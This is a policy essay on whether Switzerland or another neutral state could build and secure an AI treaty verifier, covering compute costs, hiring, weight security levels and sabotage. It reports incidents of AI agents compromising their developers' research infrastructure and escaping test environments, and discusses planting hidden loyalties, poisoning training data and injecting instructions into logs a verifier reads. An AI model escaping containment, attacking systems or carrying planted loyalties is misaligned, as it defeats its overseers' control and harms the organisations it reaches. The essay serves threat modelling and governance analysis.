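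If a neutral follower's $100 million final run took between a tenth and a quarter of its research compute, as final runs did at these three companies, the whole programme would need roughly $400 million to $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent two to five machines the size of Alps for a year. This estimate assumes engineers as efficient as xAI's. At Apertus's efficiency, the builder would need about twice as many machines and twice as much money. The estimate also assumes that the builder learns most of what it needs from others, since Anthropic spent far more to discover how to get such good models from runs of this size.

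Some ways of learning from other developers' models would be awkward for a neutral state. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If Switzerland secretly did the same, it would be taking from a company it was supposed to inspect, and its verifier might pick up Claude's biases along with its skills. A treaty could require American and Chinese companies to supply such material openly and in equal amounts, but inspectors would still have to check that it wasn't designed to plant unwanted behaviour in the verifier.

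### Two plans for a coalition

Small states could also pool their resources. Two published plans give some idea of what a much richer group of countries might manage together, which puts an upper limit on what any member could do alone.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some compute but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The November 2025 memo puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. More recent data from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, show where chips have gone since 2022, with 72% of the computing power going to the United States and about 10% to China. The rest of the world has more computing power than China, but it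 is spread across many countries.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that existing and planned machines could probably support frontier models for the next few years, if their owners coordinated them. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, was already running, and France was due to add another large one in 2026. The partners could link data centres across borders for a single training run, although Abecassis and colleagues accept that having the chips in one place is still an advantage. They also assume that American companies will keep selling chips to the partners.

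The memo's cost projections start from xAI's spending in 2025 and assume that past growth rates continue. The projected cost of the leading training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The cluster forecast already looks much too low. The memo projected $5.7 billion for 2026, but Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August. Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole data centre, while the memo's covers only the computers and networking, but that cannot explain a sixfold difference. The forecast for training runs may be too high, at least for models like most of this year's Claudes.

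In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. It would need at least 3 million Blackwell-generation Nvidia chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. The chips and their data centres would cost $275–300 billion. Another $25 billion would go on renting chips and taking over public supercomputers, so that researchers could start before the new sites were ready. Most of the rest would pay for staff and for subsidies to keep the support of voters and host regions.

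For the chip figure, Leicht assumed that the project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than the laboratory but might do more research. Leicht admits to not being an expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude, but the price agrees with what companies pay. Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, and Leicht allows $50–55 billion because a newcomer would pay more in a crowded market.

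Both plans rule out a country acting alone. Abecassis and colleagues think that a single bridge power could sustain a frontier programme only by putting its economy on something like a war footing. Leicht writes that "no single country could" do it, because capital markets outside the United States and China are too shallow and no government could pay for it alone.

The plans differ on whether efficiency can replace scale. Abecassis and colleagues say the partnership need not match American spending at first. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets, and want the partners to bet on new methods, particularly for making AI reliable. Leicht replies that only one known method reaches the frontier, and it requires enormous amounts of compute. The low prices quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run. If a radically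 better method exists, a laboratory with more chips and researchers will probably find it first.

The evidence favours Leicht for a builder that has to lead, since DeepSeek and Mistral got close to the frontier but stayed behind it. Abecassis and colleagues have the better case for a verifier that reads declared records, which only needs to be close to the frontier. Z.ai and MiniMax got that close on less than 5% of OpenAI's research compute budget. An enforcer that had to break into a great power's hidden project would need roughly the budget Leicht describes, and even that might only match the strongest American laboratory.

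A coalition large enough to afford the project would also struggle to be seen as neutral. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders, with Switzerland and Norway as possible partners. Most EU members and Canada belong to NATO, and Australia is a US ally. The Chinese government would see little difference between an AI system built by this group and one built by US allies.

The EU's planned "gigafactories" are the closest Europe has to a large public compute project. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips. But in June 2026, Leicht cited them as an example of a good idea that the European Commission had watered down. A neutral builder that relied on them would also have to compete with European companies and universities for time on the chips.

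### What rich small states could afford

Switzerland uses a little under 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Grok 4's training run took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, about half a percent of that, so the Swiss grid could supply one such run. But Leicht's project, running continuously at 5 to 6 gigawatts, would use 44–53 terawatt-hours a year, most of Switzerland's current consumption. It would also cost $125 billion a year, about an eighth of the country's economic output of roughly $1 trillion.

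Norway could raise the money more easily. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, holds around $2 trillion, so the full $500 billion would take about a quarter of it. But the government's guideline is to withdraw about 3% a year over time, or some $60 billion. That is less than half of the project's annual cost, and the national budget already depends on those withdrawals. Norway also belongs to NATO, so it would not count as neutral.

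The United Arab Emirates also has large wealth funds and cheap energy. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, the training run took 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 60% of the total for Apertus, which came two years later. The institute used up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have about as much power as Leicht's whole project. But American companies are to operate the data centres and the American government decides which chips go into them, so the UAE would not be free to use the computing power as it chose.

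Singapore has less room. Its government counted about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in 2024, not much more than Colossus 2 uses for AI alone, and planned to allow at least 300 megawatts more. Singapore has mostly adapted other people's models. Its SEA-LION project further trains existing models, including Apertus, for Southeast Asian languages. Teo told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Alps is probably already big enough for a treaty builder that adapted a base model in the same way.

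Training a new model at about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is more ambitious but still affordable. A follower's programme might cost $400 million to $1 billion, which is at most about 0.1% of Switzerland's GDP. The builder could rent the chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share is growing. Renting would let the builder start quickly and spread the cost, but would give it less control over the chips than owning them.

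Using existing public machines would avoid the cost of renting, but other researchers want them too. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public compute, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that people disagree about how to divide that compute. CSCS lent the project extra chips from other parts of Alps so that it could meet its release deadline. CSCS could not keep lending chips to a verifier that had to be run and trained for as long as the treaty lasted.

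A frontier programme would strain the finances of even the richest of these countries. Anthropic's compute spending is running at close to $40 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. The current figure is about 4% of Swiss output and several times what Switzerland spends on its army. Even the leading laboratories may not be able to raise enough money alone for the infrastructure they plan, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Those laboratories can cover part of the cost with revenue from customers, whereas a treaty verifier would depend entirely on government funding.

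A small state would also lose ground while it built its data centre. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a small state ordered a site equal to today's largest and took two years to build it, the site would open with about a tenth of the computing power of the largest one at that time. Unless the treaty capped the leaders' clusters, the state would then have to keep buying chips at the leaders' pace to avoid falling further behind.

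## Could it hire the people?

A builder with enough chips would still need people who know how to train large models. Leicht estimates that a project aiming for the frontier would spend about $65 billion of its $500 billion budget on staff over four years. Part of the staff money would compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving their old companies. The last column shows Leicht's figures divided by headcount and by four years.

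| Group | People | Cost over four years | Per person per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Founders | about 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | about 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
| Other technical staff | about 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
| Forfeited shares | | at least $10 billion | |

Leicht calls these figures speculation, and they are not quite consistent. Leicht assumes a senior researcher would cost $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–5 billion for all 150, not $10 billion. The figure for other technical staff matters more because it is by far the largest.

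Anthropic's accounts provide a check on the cost of staff. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). They cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter, which *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts at an average of $106,920 each per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At that rate, 3,000 people would cost about $15 billion over four years.

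Leicht has reasons for a higher estimate. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that shares made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's quarterly staff bill. A public project could not offer shares that might multiply in value, so it would have to pay more cash. Anthropic's average also includes sales and office staff, who presumably earn less than engineers. Even so, $40 billion looks like an upper estimate.

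A treaty builder could do without many of the jobs at the leading AI companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the vacancies those companies advertised in March. At Anthropic, 31% were in sales and related work and 12% in research. At OpenAI, the shares were 28% and 7%. Vacancies may not reflect a company's existing staff, but they give an idea of how many kinds of work go into a frontier model. Anthropic wanted engineers to direct the design of data-centre cooling, lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts, and people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise. Headcounts also leave out outsourced labour, which varies between companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*.

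A follower can be much smaller. MiniMax reported 385 employees in its IPO prospectus, and Anthropic was among the leaders when it had fewer than 1,000. A verifier built on a downloaded model needs no pre-training team, so perhaps 300 technical staff could build and maintain it, in addition to the inspectors who check its findings. At Anthropic's average cost per person, those 300 would cost just under $400 million a year. An enforcer that had to stay at the frontier would need closer to Leicht's 3,000.

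### Where the researchers come from

Abecassis and colleagues think that countries other than the United States and China could find enough talent. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. In their view, a group of them might "call home" a large proportion of the leading researchers, perhaps a majority.

To get this number, they took the 100 most-cited people who carried the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, in October 2025. They then used public biographies to count everyone who worked outside the United States and China or originally came from a third country. An Indian researcher who has spent 20 years in California counts, and so does an American at a university in London. Because American laboratories employ so many immigrants, the total could be high even if most of the 100 worked in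 California.

Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a model now. They accumulate over a career and go to people who publish, whereas frontier laboratories keep their most useful methods secret. An engineer who can keep 50,000 chips working on one training run may have hardly any citations. A list of 100 people is also far too short to show whether a project could hire enough staff. If 10,000 people can contribute to frontier research, a figure within Scher and colleagues' range, Leicht's project would have to hire almost a third of them.

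A person's origin also does not show whether they would move. Someone who left France for better pay and more chips may have a family in California by now. The 87 come from many countries, most of them not neutral. A Canadian might feel some duty to join a Canadian project but would have no such reason to join a Swiss one.

Even well-funded American newcomers struggle to hire experienced people. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that Reflection AI has grown to roughly 320 employees, but few are identifiable senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It expects noncompete agreements lasting 6 to 12 months to slow such companies' hiring.

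### What the United Nations could pay

An international secretariat would have to fit AI engineers into a pay system designed for administrators and diplomats. The United Nations follows the Noblemaire principle, which requires an international organisation to pay enough to attract citizens of the country with the best-paid national civil service. In practice, the benchmark is the American federal government, whose ordinary pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year. The International Civil Service Commission, which oversees the system, aims to keep UN professionals' take-home pay 10–20% above that of their American federal counterparts, and does not factor in private-sector pay.

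A senior specialist at the UN starts at roughly $100,000 a year after tax, and an under-secretary-general, who might run the whole project, earns less than $200,000. An allowance for local prices can nearly double these sums in Geneva. Anthropic's $1.3 million per employee is a cost before tax and includes benefits, so the gap is narrower than it looks. After American taxes, the average employee might keep $600,000 or $700,000, still more than three times what the senior specialist would take home in Geneva. A researcher on $5–8 million a year would keep more than ten times as much as the specialist.

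Member states could place the builder outside the common pay system. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own salaries, partly by looking at private employers. A neutral state would have even more freedom because it could set up a company, roughly the form Leicht recommends. But taxpayers would notice the salaries, since a member of the Swiss federal government earns about half of what the average Anthropic employee costs.

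Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, but also requires "due regard" to recruiting as widely as possible across the world. To meet the second requirement, the UN Secretariat sets a target range for the number of staff from each member state in certain posts. The range depends mostly on how much the state contributes to the budget, with a basic share for every member.

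This rule has some advantages for a treaty builder. It goes by nationality, so a Nigerian engineer at Google in California would count towards Nigeria's range, and a staff of many nationalities would make the verifier easier to trust. The rule would cause trouble with senior posts, for which the world has only a few hundred plausible candidates. Waiting for one from an under-represented country could take months, and the team must replace its base model several times a year. Even without that wait, the UN often takes longer than its own target of 120 days to fill a post. The Charter would let the project put competence first, though governments with few posts would probably complain.

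### What could make up for lower pay

Money alone does not keep researchers. Kabir mentions one who left Meta after a year, despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Leicht thinks recruits also want an interesting problem and a mission they believe in, and that they judge a project's chances by its leaders' research taste. A builder should therefore approach a few respected people first and let them recruit the rest.

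Fear about where AI is heading could help with recruitment. Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible public project to attract leading researchers, who they say are increasingly concerned about secretive companies. The companies have since given researchers more reason for concern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company does not yet know how to let AI take over its own improvement safely. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused part of its training for two weeks. Employees who worry about such incidents might well accept lower pay to work for a treaty verifier.

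Others with the same worries will stay at the leading companies because they think they can do more good there. A verifier that runs on last year's AI may also bore people who are used to working on models that haven't been released yet. An enforcer could repel some of the people a verifier would attract, since some of those who fear powerful AI will not want to build an AI that can attack data centres.

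Nobody has measured how many laboratory staff would accept a large pay cut for such work. But if 10,000 people have the right skills, a verifier needs to recruit only 3% of them. That seems achievable, at least if the builder pays well above the UN scale. A frontier project that needed 30% would have to match the companies' pay.

Many of the people Switzerland would need already live in Zurich and could change jobs without moving house. ETH Zurich trains them, Google employs thousands of people in the city, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices there. But American companies compete hard for them. Three researchers left Google DeepMind in late 2024 to open OpenAI's Zurich office, and within a year they had gone to Meta. The engineers who trained Apertus, a large model, may be easier to hire because they did that work on public salaries.

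Switzerland limits work permits for people from outside Europe. International organisations based there are exempt, so a secretariat in Geneva could hire such recruits more easily than a Swiss company could.

### AI agents as staff

A builder might need fewer people than these figures suggest, because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do much of a laboratory's work. OpenAI measured how long its researchers' agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the people worked. The agents write code, monitor training runs and fix faults in the research computers. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance has dropped and one team has stopped holding them.

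OpenAI could not manage with a quarter of its researchers. An hour of an agent's running time may produce much less than an hour of a person's work. When agents successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a person still had to intervene at least once in more than half of them. People also set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. So agents can replace many of the 3,000 technical staff in Leicht's plan but few of the 150 senior researchers, who are the hardest to hire.

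Agents are also expensive. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Leicht allows $3 billion for renting foreign agents during the first 18 months, or about $2,500 per employee per working day. That may not be enough for long. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, and two doublings from August would bring the median close to Leicht's allowance.

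The best agents belong to companies that the builder would inspect. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company has cut off xAI. One of xAI's founders told staff to expect "a hit on productivity", according to the news site Storyboard18. Anthropic also made Fable 5 less effective at tasks such as building systems for pre-training. The blogger Ready reports that the company first planned to do this without telling users, but agreed to make the limits visible after developers protested. A builder that did not know about such limits could waste months looking for the fault in its own work.

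Governments can also withdraw access to AI agents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on June 12 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, and that Anthropic paused both models for everyone. Such an order would cover almost everyone at a Swiss laboratory.

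The builder could instead run open-weight agents, which nobody can switch off, on its own chips. They lag behind the best closed agents but are good enough for a verifier team, which does not have to match OpenAI's pace. Later the builder could use its own model as an agent, and Leicht expects its dependence on foreign agents to fade then. But an agent that writes a verifier's training code is well placed to plant a hidden loyalty in it. Engineers would have to review that code line by line, which would use up some of the labour the agents had saved.

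### Divided loyalties

The most valuable recruits come from American and Chinese laboratories. Leicht wants former frontier staff because they bring their employers' methods with them, and calls such hiring "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". It may not work for much longer, since laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart. It would also be awkward for a neutral builder, because American and Chinese companies would each object if their methods reached engineers from the other country.

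These recruits would keep some ties to their old employers. A former Anthropic engineer may own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to go back. Those ties are a good reason not to let the engineer decide alone whether Anthropic has broken the treaty, though they are not evidence of spying. Either government could also pressure recruits who are its citizens.

The financial ties are the easiest to deal with. The builder could make recruits declare their investments, sell their shares in AI companies and wait a few years before returning to one, though each condition would make the job harder to fill. It could bar them from cases involving a former employer. It could also require one engineer from an American laboratory and one from a Chinese laboratory to approve every change to the verifier's training data. Lamerton and Roger's tests suggest that a second reader would have a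 real chance of catching a planted example.

Background checks are harder for a neutral builder than for a great power. A government normally vets people by searching police and intelligence records and by interviewing those who know them. If an applicant has spent ten years in California, most of those records are in the United States, and Switzerland would have to ask the American authorities for them. Washington could block an applicant it disliked or vouch for one of its own agents. China could do the same with applicants from Beijing. A secretariat has no police or intelligence service and would depend entirely on what governments chose to tell it.

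Few people without an American or Chinese background have trained a frontier model, so the builder could not avoid the problem by turning away everyone with such a background. Even an honest recruit may accept a bribe or give in to a threat three years later. The builder would therefore have to repeat its checks after hiring and organise the work so that no employee acting alone could change the verifier.

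## Could it protect the system from theft and sabotage?

Vetting staff would not stop hackers, burglars or missiles. A treaty system would have to withstand all of them, and attackers would have motives for targeting it that do not apply to an ordinary commercial model. A cheating state could steal a copy of the verifier and use it to practise evading detection, and the other parties might never learn of the theft because the original would still be in place. Even a state that meant to obey the treaty might want a copy to check that its rival had not rigged the system.

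Altering the system could be worth more than copying it, because whoever altered an enforcer could decide whose chips stopped working. But alteration is also easier to detect. Anyone with access to the file of weights can calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if a single byte of the file changes. Washington and Beijing could each keep the fingerprint of the version they approved and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use, without holding a copy of the weights. The comparison would not reveal a loyalty that someone planted before approval, and it fails if an intruder controls the computer that calculates the fingerprint.

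### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), provides the usual yardstick for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
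| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

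RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Eight of them are probably feasible only for states. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, perfectly securing one copy of the weights does not prevent theft if someone has left a second copy on an ordinary server.

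The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's levels cover only theft, so a builder that met them would need separate protection against tampering.

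Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements, which do cover tampering. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, knowledge years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. To defend against such an attacker, they would keep the weights in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only approved code, and nobody could work there alone.

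A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it through a link limited to one megabit per second would take about three months. Commercial laboratories struggle with such limits because their models serve millions of customers at once. A verifier sends out only its findings, which might run to a few pages per inspection, so it could use an even slower link.

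Incoming data would be a bigger problem for a verifier than for most models, because much of it would come from the states under inspection. Text can carry hidden instructions that hijack a model, or examples that corrupt its training. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area for automatic screening and human review, but they concede that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attack. A cheating state could hide its attack in the training logs that the treaty obliges the verifier to read, so it might not have to break into the builder's network.

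The verifier's location also matters, because American and Chinese companies may refuse to send their logs to Switzerland. Copies of the verifier would then have to run in California and Hangzhou, where the host governments could spend months taking the machines apart. Current chips would offer limited protection because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, their makers do not design the security features to withstand physical attack.

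### What the leading laboratories have managed

No laboratory is known to have reached SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 security once AI can replace a laboratory's research staff, but the company does not promise to do so if its competitors do not. Google DeepMind has taken a similar position, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

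The companies' reasoning is commercial as well as technical. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic fears falling behind if it adopts costly safeguards alone. A treaty builder would have no competitors, so it could accept slow, inconvenient security that a company would reject. But Anthropic also argues that developers under a credible common safety regime need not defend their weights against one another. A treaty verifier would still have to defend its weights against the treaty's parties, because its purpose is to catch those that break the rules.

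Several of this year's incidents began with ordinary mistakes or with outside contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but even brief use of a verifier would let a cheating state test some forged records.

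In other cases, the danger came from the models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside firm had misconfigured a test environment. A neutral builder would probably also use outside firms for testing. In *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that the AI platform Hugging Face detected an automated attack on its systems in July. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Security around an enforcer would therefore have to contain the system as well as keep thieves out.

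AI is also making small attackers more dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who used groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations. They obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. A builder that prepared only for attacks by the American and Chinese governments could lose its system to a much weaker attacker, who might then sell it to either government.

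Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo estimates that building full-scale sites at SL5, the top level, would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is at least three years of Swiss military spending. Under Nevo's plan, the American government would own the sites, the military would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence.

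A verifier would not need a full-scale site. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models but do no pre-training. A builder that adapts a downloaded model would need something close to this. The price of even a small site is unclear, and *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the American think tank IAPS, recommends a pilot partly to find out.

A builder that started from an open-weight model would have to keep secret only its additional training, its test cases and its methods for spotting forgeries. But these are the parts that a cheating state most wants, and an engineer could memorize some of them. A later RAND report on protecting know-how finds that know-how is much harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people.

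### How international organisations have fared

International organisations hold secrets that states want, and hackers have repeatedly broken into their networks. In July 2019, intruders entered the networks of the United Nations offices in Geneva and Vienna and of the UN human rights office. They used a flaw in SharePoint software that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. They compromised at least 42 servers, and a UN official estimated that they took about 400 gigabytes of data. The UN's technicians alerted colleagues at the end of August, but the organisation told most of its staff only to change their passwords. The public learned of the breach in January 2020, when the news agency The New Humanitarian obtained a confidential report.

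RAND would class an unpatched server as a failure at the lower security levels. Keeping a breach secret would be just as damaging for a treaty builder, because the parties would go on trusting findings from a system that an intruder might have altered. The UN's legal immunity means national data-protection laws do not force it to disclose a breach, so a treaty would have to impose that duty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, also in Geneva, was more open. In January 2022 it announced that hackers had reached the records of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, detainees and families separated by war. They had entered the previous November through another flaw that the Red Cross had not yet patched, and stayed for 70 days before a security company working for the organisation noticed them. The Red Cross assumed that they had copied the data but could not prove it.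 Part of the attackers' code would run only on the servers they had chosen, so the attack was targeted.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague detected an intrusion in September 2023 and later called it espionage, but did not publicly identify any stolen files. In June 2025 its alert systems caught a second sophisticated attack, which the court says it discovered and contained quickly.

A spy had also tried to enter the court as an intern in 2022. He arrived in the Netherlands under a Brazilian identity, but the Dutch civilian intelligence service had identified him as a Russian military intelligence officer, and the authorities sent him back to Brazil. The court had offered him the internship, which suggests that a secretariat's own background checks can do little against a false identity that a state has spent years building.

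### Relying on someone else's spies

Dutch intelligence also stopped the attempt on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), again in The Hague. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers arrived on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car at a hotel beside the organisation's headquarters. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into its wireless network. At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the men before they could break into the network or take anything, and put them on a plane home.

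The defence worked, but the OPCW did not provide it. Catching the four men required identifying them, following them and legally seizing their equipment, and the OPCW can do none of these things. It depended on the Netherlands, a NATO member, and on Britain, which was accusing Russia of the Salisbury attack. Both countries wanted the Russian operation to fail. Nobody knows whether they would have acted as firmly against an American team.

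A treaty builder in a country friendly to Washington would receive plenty of warnings about Chinese spies and perhaps few about American ones. Even if every warning were true, the builder would still be better protected against China than against the United States. It would also have to show its networks and staff lists to the intelligence services helping it, so that they knew what to protect. Those services could then exploit any weaknesses they found.

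American laboratories depend on state intelligence as well. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the threat from hostile states exceeds what any single company can handle, and recommends that the government share classified warnings with the laboratories. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) help developers detect threats. An American company would get this help from its own government, but the best-informed helper for a neutral builder is a state that the verifier has to inspect, or one of that state's allies.

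Testing the defences raises the same difficulty. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the American military's cyber command to carry out test attacks on important AI systems four times a year, because commercial testers cannot imitate the most capable states. A neutral builder could invite American and Chinese teams to attack its system separately and report what they found, but each team would be tempted to keep its best discovery to itself.

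### What each builder could supply

Switzerland has police, an army with a cyber command and a Federal Intelligence Service. It can arrest spies and, with a court's permission, tap phones. The intelligence service took part in the operation against the four Russians, who had train tickets to Switzerland and were interested in a laboratory at Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. According to an American indictment, two of the men had already broken into a Lausanne hotel's wireless network in 2016 and taken over the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official.

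The Swiss service has only a few hundred staff, while RAND cites the head of the FBI as suggesting that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Hackers spent over a year in the networks of RUAG, a defence company owned by the Swiss government, and took about 23 gigabytes of data before the authorities discovered them in 2016. Switzerland could probably run a site at SL3 and, with years of investment, approach SL4. It would still need foreign partners for early warning of a top-priority operation, and most of its close partners are Western. The Chinese government would also remember that the CIA once secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

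Singapore has similar powers and has invested heavily in cyber defence. In 2018 hackers took the personal data of 1.5 million patients from its largest health group, along with the prime minister's prescriptions. In 2022 Singapore made its Digital and Intelligence Service a fourth branch of the armed forces. Even so, the government disclosed in July 2025 that a group called UNC3886 was attacking critical infrastructure. The security firm Mandiant links the group to China, but Singapore did not name a country. That may be sensible for a small trading state, but if the builder of a frontier system under a treaty could not say who had attacked it, the other parties would not know who was responsible.

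A secretariat could provide the least protection of its own. It can hire guards, buy software and pay a security company, as the Red Cross did, though many of the largest such companies are American. It relies on its host country for policing, counterintelligence and air defence. The host is also in the best position to attack it, because the host controls the power supply and the roads, issues the visas, and can send the police to an employee's home. RAND warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Legal immunity lets a secretariat keep the police out of its offices, but it cannot stop a secret operation.

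### Sabotage and physical attack

A state that could not copy or alter the system might try to sabotage it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. The worm showed operators normal readings while it damaged the machines. An attacker might similarly corrupt the meter data that a verifier relies on, without touching the model. The verifier's findings would then be wrong, even though the model's weights would still match their fingerprint.

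A small system is much easier to protect physically than a large one. Roughly 4,000 chips of the kind used to train Apertus would draw about 5 megawatts and could fit inside a mountain. Swiss companies already run data centres in former military bunkers. A frontier project drawing 5 gigawatts would fill several enormous sites, with power lines and cooling equipment in plain view. Switzerland could not protect those sites from a determined missile attack. It has ordered American Patriot air-defence systems, but in 2025 the United States delayed the deliveries to supply Ukraine first. Singapore has a stronger air force for its size but almost no space to spread out its data centres.

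Some strategists expect powerful states to attack AI projects as a matter of policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state cannot safely let a rival build a vastly more powerful AI, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Each power would therefore disable a threatening project before it was finished, and, knowing this, none would try to build one. The attacks could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, with bombing as a last resort.

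*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence requires states to have clear red lines that they can monitor, and both the ability and the will to carry out their threats. Security at the projects must be strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Governments may also be too slow to develop the methods they need, and nobody knows whether they could sabotage the same project repeatedly or whether leaders would accept the risk of war.

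*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by quieter means, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Any power that feared an enforcer protected at SL5 would face this problem. The parties could reduce the danger by giving both powers a right to watch the work, so that neither had to rely on spies or guess how far the builder had got.

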